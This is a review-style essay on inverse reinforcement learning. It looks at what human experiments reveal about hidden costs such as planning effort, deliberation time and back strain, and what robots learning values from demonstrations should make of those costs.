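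The experiment shows that people plan less when planning takes longer, but not that people who plan little without delays do so because they mind planning. They may instead not know which places matter, since Felso's participants had to learn the range of values for themselves. A quiz afterwards found no relation between this knowledge and the inferred costs, but its multiple-choice questions may have been too easy. People may also care less about later gains. Adding discounting and risk aversion to the model improved the fit, but the resulting simulations didn't match what people did.

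Felso also cites a 2023 study by Becker and colleagues in which prompts to reflect led people to use more far-sighted strategies. The prompts didn't lower the cost of clicking, so some of the short-sightedness may have come from not having thought of a better strategy. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling people the possible values and then multiplying the bonus by ten. People who dislike planning should plan more for the larger bonus, while people who still don't see why the outer places matter should keep looking at the near ones.

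Even if the inferred costs are accurate for this game, they may not apply outside it. In a further study of about 700 people, the inferred costs didn't predict how participants described their own planning after Felso accounted for demographic differences and IQ.

### Rewards in the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (*Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, 2024) gave people ten puzzles with four disks, then five puzzles with five disks. All the disks started on the first peg, and the target was a random arrangement with the largest disk on one of the other two pegs. People could use up to one and a half times the minimum number of moves. They scored 10 points for solving a puzzle and 10 more for each unused move.

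Some people also saw "good move +2" or "bad move −2" after each move, depending on whether it brought them closer to the target. Others saw a sub-goal, which was to stack the three smaller disks on the spare peg so that the largest could move to the right peg. Reaching the sub-goal earned 5 points. The feedback and sub-goals appeared only in the four-disk puzzles.

| Condition | Four-disk puzzles solved | Five-disk puzzles solved |
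|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 58% | 28% |
| Numeric feedback | 91.5% | 41% |
| Sub-goal only | 52.5% | 22% |
| Sub-goal and numeric feedback | 94% | 54% |

Gupta and colleagues applied maximum entropy IRL to the last five four-disk puzzles in three of these conditions. Under the stated goal, only the target should carry a reward, apart from the 5 points for the sub-goal. The inferred rewards were quite different:

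- **No feedback:** Rewards were spread over arrangements throughout the puzzle, including many with the largest disk on the wrong peg.
- **Numeric feedback:** Arrangements with the largest disk on the right peg had more reward, and those with it on the wrong peg had less.
- **Sub-goal and numeric feedback:** This pattern was stronger still. When the researchers allowed rewards in only eight arrangements, the wrong peg had none.

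In all three conditions, the arrangements just before and after the largest disk moves to the right peg tended to have high rewards, especially where people did well.

The rewards inferred for having the largest disk on the wrong peg don't show that people without feedback wanted it there. Gupta and colleagues attribute those rewards mainly to failed attempts, and the rewards shrank when they used only successful ones. The algorithm treats someone who makes a wrong turn and runs out of moves as if they had ended where they wanted to be. The high rewards around the largest disk's move have a similar explanation, because everyone who solves the puzzle has to pass through those arrangements. The researchers also combined puzzles with different targets, so the method had to spread reward over many arrangements even if each person wanted only to reach the target of the puzzle they were solving.

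The feedback helps to separate what people want from what they know. Its points counted towards the score, but they add up to the same total for every solution of a given puzzle, because each bad move requires an extra good move to make up for it. This is potential shaping, so it doesn't change which solution scores best, but it does add information. People with feedback solved far more puzzles, and they still did better on the five-disk puzzles, where they got no feedback. Without feedback, the 5 points for a sub-goal didn't help.

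This is good evidence that most people in the first condition were trying to reach the target but didn't know how. A direct test would be to stop someone whose largest disk is on the wrong peg and offer to move all the disks to the target for them, with full points. Anyone who valued the wrong arrangement for its own sake would refuse.

### The cost of taking longer to decide

An instruction to answer correctly doesn't specify how long to think. In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making* (2012), Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues inferred the cost of this time from the decisions of six people and two monkeys. The subjects watched moving dots on a screen and reported the overall direction as soon as they were ready. Some trials were much harder than others.

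The model assumes that the observer tries to maximise

(average reward − average cost of gathering evidence) / average time per trial

Waiting a little longer is then worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds

(*c*(*t*) + ρ) × extra time

Here ρ is the reward the observer could earn per second by moving on to later trials, and *c*(*t*) is the further cost per second of gathering evidence, such as the effort of paying attention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. If waiting another half second would raise the chance of being right from 80% to 84%, it would gain 0.04 points on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if ρ + *c*(*t*) is less than 0.08 points per second.

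The stated rewards and the timing of the trials determine ρ, so only *c*(*t*) is a hidden cost. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that this cost was roughly constant at first and then rose. Neither a cost of zero nor a constant cost could explain the decisions.

People may settle for less certainty as time passes even if their cost isn't rising, because a trial that is taking a long time is probably a hard one, and watching for longer may not help much. The model includes this effect and still fits people's choices only if the cost rises. But in the model, people combine all the evidence perfectly. If they actually forget what they saw earlier or lose concentration, waiting helps them less than the model predicts, and the fitted cost may be too high as a result.

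Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, changed the cost of time directly. Four trained people gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for each error, and were told to earn as many points per minute as possible. After 10 sessions, the experimenters secretly added deadlines to half the trials. A trial that ran past its deadline ended as if the person had blinked. The deadlines would have cut off about 10% of trials if nobody had changed their behaviour.

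People sped up, and the deadlines cut off fewer than 5% of trials. They took 34% less time when the dots had no overall direction, where waiting could never help, but only 9% less when the direction was clearest. They also made slightly more errors. Before and after the change, their rules for when to stop were close to those that earn the most points per minute, although the shape of the rule differed from person to person.

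A hidden cost may therefore explain little or none of these people's behaviour, because the instructions already gave them a reason to save time. To isolate a hidden cost, an experimenter could make every trial last equally long, however early the person answers, so that answering early gains nothing under the stated rewards. If people still stopped watching before the end, it would be because attention has a hidden cost for them or because they believe they have nothing more to learn. Paying them more for correct answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

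### Risk in the balloon task

Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 23 students who pumped up virtual balloons. Each pump added 10 points, but if the balloon burst, the student lost all the points from that balloon. The bursting point was equally likely to be any pump from 1 to 128. The students didn't know these odds and were told to earn as many points as possible over 30 balloons.

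The best strategy is to stop after 64 pumps, and the students made an average of 29, less than half of that. This average understates how many pumps they were aiming for, because it includes balloons that burst before the student wanted to stop. Someone who always aims for 64 pumps will average only about 48. Someone who always aims for 33 will average 29 and burst 26% of their balloons, the same share as the students burst. That person would expect 245 points per balloon instead of the possible 320, which is a substantial loss but a smaller one than the average number of pumps suggests.

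Liu and colleagues divided the students into risk-prone and risk-averse groups by how much they pumped, and used maximum entropy IRL to find what mattered to each group. The number of pumps so far mattered more in the risk-prone group, while bursts on the previous balloon and the average stopping point mattered more in the risk-averse group.

The first result may partly reflect how the researchers formed the groups. The second is hard to interpret as something people want. People are unlikely to value a pump number because the last balloon burst there, but someone still learning the odds would take that burst into account. In this case, the inferred rewards may mostly describe how people learn.

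Liu and colleagues say the students didn't learn the true reward function. A student who thinks balloons burst somewhere between pumps 1 and 66 should stop at 33, even if they don't dislike risk. So should a student who knows the real odds but values points only in proportion to their number raised to the power 0.35. Telling students the odds would distinguish these two explanations, since only the second student would keep stopping at 33.

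### Exploring after finding the best reward

Researchers can also use forward models to identify aims that an experimenter didn't mention. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 people moved between images on a screen by choosing one of three disks. They had to find a goal image five times. The experimenters told them there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but designed the task so that each person would in practice reach only one of them. One part of the environment contained 50 images that appeared in random order and didn't lead to any goal.

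People who had found the 2-franc goal searched longest and spent the most time among the random images. This is consistent with the stated rewards, because they had good reason to think a better goal existed. People who had found the 4-franc goal had nothing more to gain, but some kept visiting the random images too.

The researchers modelled people as seeking both money and novelty. Simulations of this model reproduced the main patterns, including that the 2-franc group didn't search less over time. An ideal explorer seeking only information would have lost interest in the random images.

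Modirshanechi and colleagues also tested whether people had failed to learn the way back, by asking everyone at the end to draw how the images were connected. At least 75% got each link right along the path from the dead ends to the last image before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. Poor learning is therefore unlikely to explain the behaviour of the group as a whole. But the 4-franc group, where a taste for novelty would be clearest, drew somewhat less accurate maps than the 2-franc group. It would help to know whether the people in the 4-franc group who kept exploring had drawn the path correctly. Displaying the path during the task would be a stronger test, because anyone who still visited the random images would be choosing to.

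### Two goals and a small loss

*Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* (Ott, Marković and colleagues, 2020) compared 89 people with a program that planned perfectly. In each round, people accepted or rejected 15 offers to add points to one of two scores or move a point from one to the other. They earned 5 cents if one score reached 10 points, 10 cents if both did, and nothing if neither did. They could try to raise both scores together or get one to 10 points first.

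Early in a round, 42% of the choices that revealed which of these strategies a person was using differed from the program's. Near the end, people chose almost perfectly. Ott and colleagues explain this with a model in which people start with a general preference for one or both goals, and rely more on planning as the end approaches and planning gets easier.

People earned an average of 388.5 cents, compared with 405 for the program, so their regret was 16.5 cents over 900 choices, or less than a fiftieth of a cent per choice. If planning a choice properly bothers someone even as much as losing that amount, a rough preference is the better strategy. This also makes it almost impossible to measure here how much planning bothers people, because anything above that amount would justify the shortcut.

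Two other explanations are also possible. People may have been unable to work out the best early choices, or they may have valued reaching both goals more than the extra 5 cents justified. The model allows for the second possibility by letting people overvalue or undervalue that reward. An experimenter could investigate further by showing people the program's recommended choice for free. People who find planning effortful or difficult should follow the recommendation, while people who are set on reaching both goals should ignore it whenever following it would mean settling for one.

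## What the mismatch means for machines that learn values from demonstrations

Suppose a warehouse worker with a sore back teaches a robot to fetch boxes. Her instructions are to fetch them as quickly as possible. When the same item is on the floor and on a waist-high shelf, she takes it from the shelf, even if the shelf is further away. She puts every box down on a bench and slows down at a blind corner. Inverse reinforcement learning shows that she treats bending down once as equivalent to 15 extra seconds. The robot can't get a sore back, so its designers have to decide what it should do with this cost.

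### Three ways to treat the cost of bending

The robot could adopt the whole inferred cost, as ordinary IRL does. It could keep only time, the part mentioned in the instructions. Or it could treat both the instructions and the demonstrations as evidence about what the worker wants. The first two options lead to different mistakes.

| Situation | Adopt the whole cost | Keep only time | What the worker would want |
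|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a box from the floor is 10 seconds quicker than using the shelf | Uses the shelf | Takes the box from the floor | Take the box from the floor |
| Leaving a box on the floor for her to unpack is 10 seconds quicker than using the bench | Uses the bench | Leaves the box on the floor | Use the bench |
| Slowing down at the blind corner takes 5 seconds | Slows down | Keeps its speed | Probably slow down |

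A robot that adopts the worker's whole cost wastes time avoiding back strain it can't suffer. If it adopts only the time cost, it makes the worker bend and may run into someone at the corner. Adopting the whole cost seems the safer mistake here, but if the worker's back also made her drop boxes instead of lowering them, the robot would learn to drop boxes.

The demonstrations can't show why the worker minds bending. She may mind it because it hurts her back, or she may think that nobody should bend while carrying a box, perhaps because the contents spill. These reasons can't be told apart by watching her carry boxes, because she is always both the person bending and the person whose back hurts. Watching her in more kinds of task, as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, would help only if someone else sometimes did the carrying.

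A robot that treats her behaviour as evidence can assign a probability to each explanation, say 80% to the sore back and 20% to the spilling. The expected cost of its own bending is then 20% of 15 seconds, or 3 seconds, which is less than the 10 seconds that bending saves, so it takes the box from the floor. When it puts a box down, it uses the bench, because the worker would later have to bend to pick up a box left on the floor, and that costs 15 seconds under either explanation.

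This gives the right answers only because of the 80%, which didn't come from the demonstrations. If the robot thought spilling was more than two-thirds likely, it would avoid bending. The robot could also ask. If it doesn't, it has a 20% chance of losing a net 5 seconds on every box it takes from the floor, an average loss of 1 second per box. A 10-second question therefore saves time on average if there are more than ten such boxes.

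### Is an implicit cost a value?

When people depart from their instructions, they may be acting on something they value, since they give something up to do it. A worker who loses time to protect her back knows that she does, and would do it again. Instructions are also often incomplete, especially about things everyone takes for granted, such as not knocking over a colleague at the corner. A machine that ignores everything the instructions don't mention will ignore such safety margins too.

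On the other hand, many inferred costs describe a person's body. The worker would gladly be rid of her sore back and the cost it creates. Someone whose hand is less steady in large movements benefits from making smaller ones, but a robot with a steady arm would gain nothing by copying them.

Even a cost that reflects a real value may be too large or too small for a machine. People can walk close to a colleague because they can stop within a step. A heavy robot may need to stay further away. A light, precise one could safely pass much closer, but the colleague might still dislike having it so near.

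One way to find out whether people value what they do is to ask whether they want a machine to do the same for them. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove along a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode in four simulated self-driving cars. One car replayed the student's own driving, one replayed another student's, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that students wouldn't recognise their own driving by its quirks.

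The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, with larger gaps to other cars and lower speeds at junctions. Most thought they were choosing their own style. In each of the four driving tasks, 80 to 93% preferred the car they thought drove most like them, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which car that was. The correlation between how defensively they drove and how defensively they thought they drove was only 0.40.

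A car that learned from these students' driving would therefore tend to drive more aggressively than they liked. Perhaps they value caution, but impatience or the effort of keeping a steady gap makes them less cautious at the wheel. Or they may want different things as drivers and as passengers. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. In that case, the cost inferred from their driving could reflect what they really value when they drive, but not when someone else does.

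The evidence for a general preference is fairly weak. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in another the students preferred a slightly less defensive style than their own. The overall test also treated about 60 preferences as independent, although they came from 15 people. The simulator didn't move, which may have affected how fast the cars seemed to be going.

Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports a different result for people who trust AI and self-driving cars. They wanted a self-driving car that matched their own driving, and the aggressiveness they wanted from it didn't differ significantly from their own. But most of Basu's students also chose the car they thought drove like them, and many of them were mistaken about which car did. A stated wish for a matching car is therefore weak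 evidence that people would like a car trained on recordings of their driving.

### Showing a task and doing it

The worker may also behave differently because she is teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who chooses demonstrations by what an observer would infer from them:

probability of showing a path ∝ (probability the observer gives to the true reward after seeing that path)^α

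Suppose a person can cross a grid by a white path or an equally short purple one. White tiles are always safe, but the observer doesn't know whether purple ones are. Someone who is just doing the task takes the purple path 50% of the time if it is safe and 10% of the time if it isn't. An observer who starts undecided will put the probability that purple is safe at 83% after seeing someone take the purple path, and at 36% after seeing them take the white one. If purple is in fact safe, a teacher with α = 1 will choose the purple path 70% of the time.

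Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 people each. In the first, people moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others earned one if a partner could work out the goal from their path. When the choice of path could distinguish the goals, people showing the goal to a partner took the more informative path 61% of the time, compared with 35% for people who only had to reach it.

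The second experiment had three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or lose the player 2 points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it went out of their way to visit different safe colours. The demonstrators revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps had no penalty.

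A standard IRL algorithm with no model of teaching recovered the true rewards more accurately when people were showing how to do the task than when they were just doing it. This is encouraging for robot designers, who may be able to get better data just by telling people that a machine will learn from them. But Ho and colleagues had prevented the algorithm from assigning a positive reward to any coloured tile. Without this restriction, it might have assigned positive rewards to safe tiles because people went back and forth over them.

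When people demonstrate a task to teach it, they have an additional aim that a researcher studying implicit costs may mistake for a preference. The worker might take the corner more slowly than usual so that the robot notices. A robot that doesn't know she is exaggerating will overestimate how much she cares about taking the corner slowly. She might also bend once, despite the pain, to show the robot that bending is allowed.

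### Assuming the wrong options

A robot can misread a choice if it is wrong about the person's options, as with the walker who didn't know about the flat road. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who seems to like flashy packaging and high prices only because they didn't notice the cheaper pack of peanuts.

Suppose the worker now has to move a stack of boxes. Her back limits her to carrying them one at a time, which takes 20 minutes, or dragging them, which takes 40. She carries them. The robot uses the Boltzmann rule and starts undecided about whether each minute is worth −0.1 or +0.1 units to her. Its conclusion depends on which options it assumes she had.

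| Options the robot assumes | Probability that she likes taking longer |
|---|---|
| Carrying one at a time, dragging | 12% |
| The same, plus carrying two at a time (12 minutes) and using a trolley (8 minutes) | 42% |
| Carrying one or two at a time, using a trolley | 79% |

In the last row, the robot has added two options she didn't have and left out the only one worse than her choice. Her choice now seems to be the slowest method available, so the robot concludes the opposite of the truth.

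Freedman and colleagues studied such errors in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming the person had a different set of paths to choose from. The researchers measured how many points the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set.

| Paths the robot assumed | Could the person have taken the best path? | Average loss |
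|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones and others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row because the error often didn't change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, with a maximum loss of 24.7. As in the last case with the boxes, the person's choice could then be the worst option the robot considered.

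Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, so that it is less likely to leave out bad ones the person rejected. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve the worker's problem. Even when the robot's list includes dragging, it is much less sure than it should be that she dislikes wasting time, because it doesn't know that she can't lift two boxes. Freedman and colleagues also chose most of the sets of paths at random, so their averages don't show how often people's real limitations would cause serious errors.

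In one simulation of a realistic bias, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The best path avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected this path, and lost 0.666 points as a result.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A new worker might spend her first morning learning where things are. Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator's policy is fixed, so they treat her early detours as evidence about what she wants. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who were still learning to move around a 5 × 5 grid with two rewards and a hole. With 25 possible combinations of rewards, an observer who was just guessing would give the true one a probability of 4%.

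After 181 demonstrations, an observer who wrongly assumed that the demonstrator followed a fixed policy still gave the true rewards a probability of just over 4%. The early demonstrations were the most misleading. Observers did much better if they knew that the demonstrator was learning, even when they were somewhat wrong about how. For one type of learner, these observers gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20% across most of the learning rules that Giles and Chan tried.

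People's behaviour while they are learning can even reveal preferences that their practised behaviour does not show. Suppose a person can press either of two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning may press the first button, get an apple and press it again, which suggests that they like apples.

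Giles and Chan also created a task in which four reward functions led to the same behaviour after practice because they differed only by shaping. Changes in behaviour during learning could still reveal the true one, but only if the observer knew how the demonstrator learned and what they expected at the start. All the demonstrators in the study were simulated, and with a real person researchers would have to infer these things too. A simpler precaution is to let people practise before recording them, as many experiments already do.

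### Two early proposals

Several researchers have proposed that a robot should interact with the person instead of just watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In principle, this avoids the robot's mistake with the boxes on the floor. The reward belongs to the worker, so sparing her back is valuable but sparing the robot's arm isn't, unless she has some other reason to avoid bending.

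In the best solutions to this game, the person teaches and the robot asks questions or takes actions to learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who acts as if they were alone may do worse than one who teaches. The worker could get more done by demonstrating what the robot still needs to learn than by fetching every box in her usual way.

In the published reviews, the NeurIPS conference's reviewers objected that the paper had no experiment with real data. They also objected that its counterexample gave the demonstrator and the learner different actions, so teaching might not help if both had the same ones. The second objection matters less for the warehouse, where the robot can lift things that the worker can't.

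Solving the game was also very slow, because the number of possible actions in the calculation grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows the reward. The method also doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. But the robot still needs an accurate model of how the person chooses, and a sore back missing from that model would cause errors here too.

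*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) starts from the instructions. It treats a stated reward as a *proxy*, an imperfect attempt to describe the true reward. The central assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains it, is that designers tend to choose a proxy that works well in the situations they have in mind:

probability of stating a proxy ∝ exp(α × true reward earned by following the proxy in those situations)

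Suppose a supervisor tells the robot to minimise time while picturing a warehouse where every box is on a waist-high shelf. This instruction works well there whether or not bending matters, so the robot can't infer anything about bending from it. If the robot later finds boxes on the floor, it should be unsure what to do. The method then makes it avoid actions whose true reward is very uncertain. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this reduced reward hacking in experiments, which means scoring well on the stated reward without doing what the designer wanted. In a later version, the robot also asks the user about the uncertain cases.

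The same reasoning gives a way to combine an instruction with demonstrations:

probability of a reward ∝ prior probability × probability of the instruction given that reward × probability of the demonstrations given that reward

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines several stated rewards in this way, one for each environment. It assumes that the designer writes each reward independently, which may not be true of omissions. A supervisor who forgets about people's backs in one warehouse will probably forget about them in the next, so ten instructions that don't mention bending may be hardly better evidence than one.

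### Asking about neglected features

A person teaching a robot may also fail to show something they care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so they pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

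Merker and colleagues published a method for this problem in May 2026. It gives each feature its own level of consistency:

probability of a movement ∝ exp(sum over features of α × weight × feature value)

If α is zero for the laptop, the demonstrations give no information about the laptop's weight in the cost function. The method therefore simulates how much each feature would vary between demonstrations if people did or didn't attend to it, then looks for features that vary a lot in the real demonstrations. The robot names the feature that people may have ignored and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it relies on each set mainly for the features that people attended to at the time.

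In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this generally worked better than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested the request on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features in every condition. The scores measure how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's choice of movements, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst movements.

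| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |
| Named the doubtful feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, but much of the benefit came from how the method weighted the demonstrations. Without this weighting, the change after naming the feature was −0.017. With the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature did change what people said they emphasised, and it justified the robot's use of the weighting, but it didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred this approach, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred a request with no explanation.

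The experiment was also easier than a real case, because the researchers told people what the robot should care about and always named the right feature.

With this method, the robot wouldn't ask about the worker's back. She avoids bending every time, so the feature hardly varies and the demonstrations give the robot no reason to doubt it. The method looks for values missing from the demonstrations, whereas the sore back adds a cost that the robot might wrongly adopt. To detect that, the robot would have to ask whether the features that people treat most consistently should apply to a machine.

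### Learning what people want to experience

A robot could instead learn a reward for what happens to the person. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, published such a method in September 2026 for assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which help people to move. The reward depends on outcomes like how much energy the user spends. The method works in a loop:

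1. The robot tries a new setting, and sensors measure the outcomes for the user.
2. The user says whether they prefer it to the previous setting.
3. One model learns which outcomes each setting produces, and another learns which outcomes the user prefers.
4. The robot chooses the next setting that should best reduce its uncertainty about close comparisons.

Finally, the robot uses both models to find the best setting. If a new device allows only some of the settings, the robot can search those using the same preferences.

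This would account for the worker's back correctly if strain on her back were one of the outcomes. The strain stays the same when the robot bends, but increases when it leaves boxes on the floor for her. The designers wouldn't have to decide in advance whether her dislike of bending was a value or a feature of her body.

Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes. It needed about 413 comparisons to predict their preferences with an error of 10%, compared with 563 for a standard way of choosing comparisons and 958 for choosing them at random. At 2 minutes each, 413 comparisons would take almost 14 hours, which is far too long for most users. But the method needed only about 50 comparisons, or 100 minutes, to reach the same accuracy on pairs that differed more clearly. This may be enough in practice, since a user loses little if the robot gets a very close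 comparison wrong.

The method made many more errors when the list left out an outcome that mattered to the user, but only a few more when it included irrelevant ones. So designers should include strain if they think it might matter. A reward learned from one person's experience may also leave out effects on other people, such as the colleague behind the blind corner. The method hasn't yet been tried on real users, who may be less consistent than simulated ones or may not notice some outcomes until much later.

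### Learning altruism from two groups

Sharing is a different kind of implicit cost, because many people would want a machine to adopt it. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used IRL to learn about sharing from 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a cooking game in which they scored points by delivering onion soups within 60 seconds. The other cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk further for onions and kept asking for help. Players could give it an onion, but this left less time for their own soups.

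In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues recorded what players did from picking up each onion to putting it down, and trained a neural network on each group's movements. In the simplified rewards they derived from these networks, having the resource oneself was worth 1, and the other player having it was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

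They then gave these numbers to agents in a new game about donating money. The agent with the Latino group's rewards donated more. This shows that a reward can carry a difference in behaviour from one task to another, which a copy of the players' movements couldn't do. But the researchers decided by hand that an onion in the player's own pot corresponds to the agent having money, and that an onion held by the other cook corresponds to the other agent having money. An agent that gets more reward when someone else has money will tend to donate more. No people played the donation game, so we don't know whether the two groups would differ in the same way.

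It's also unclear whether the numbers measure values. Oliveira and colleagues paid everyone the same however many soups they delivered, so players who shared lost points but no money. Players may have differed in how seriously they took the score, or in whether they thought the other cook was a real person. The difference between the groups may also not be entirely cultural, because about 78% of the White players were women, compared with 52% of the Latino players, and the researchers say that gender and political leaning influenced behaviour too.

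Sharing also changed quickly. In the second round, players switched sides, and the program helped half of them. The players it helped shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between Latino and White players was no longer significant in the third round. The rewards came only from the first round, so they may describe how people treat a stranger who hasn't yet had a chance to help them.

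Even if the averages are accurate, a machine that guessed how generous someone was from their group would often be wrong. The standard deviations were 0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players, both much larger than the 0.10 difference between the group averages. Oliveira and colleagues also warn that a machine that learns from a group may pick up its prejudices.

They suggest having people from both groups play the donation game to test whether the rewards predict what people do. Researchers could also ask the same people how much an agent should donate on their behalf. Like the students in the driving simulator, the players might want the agent to behave differently from how they do.
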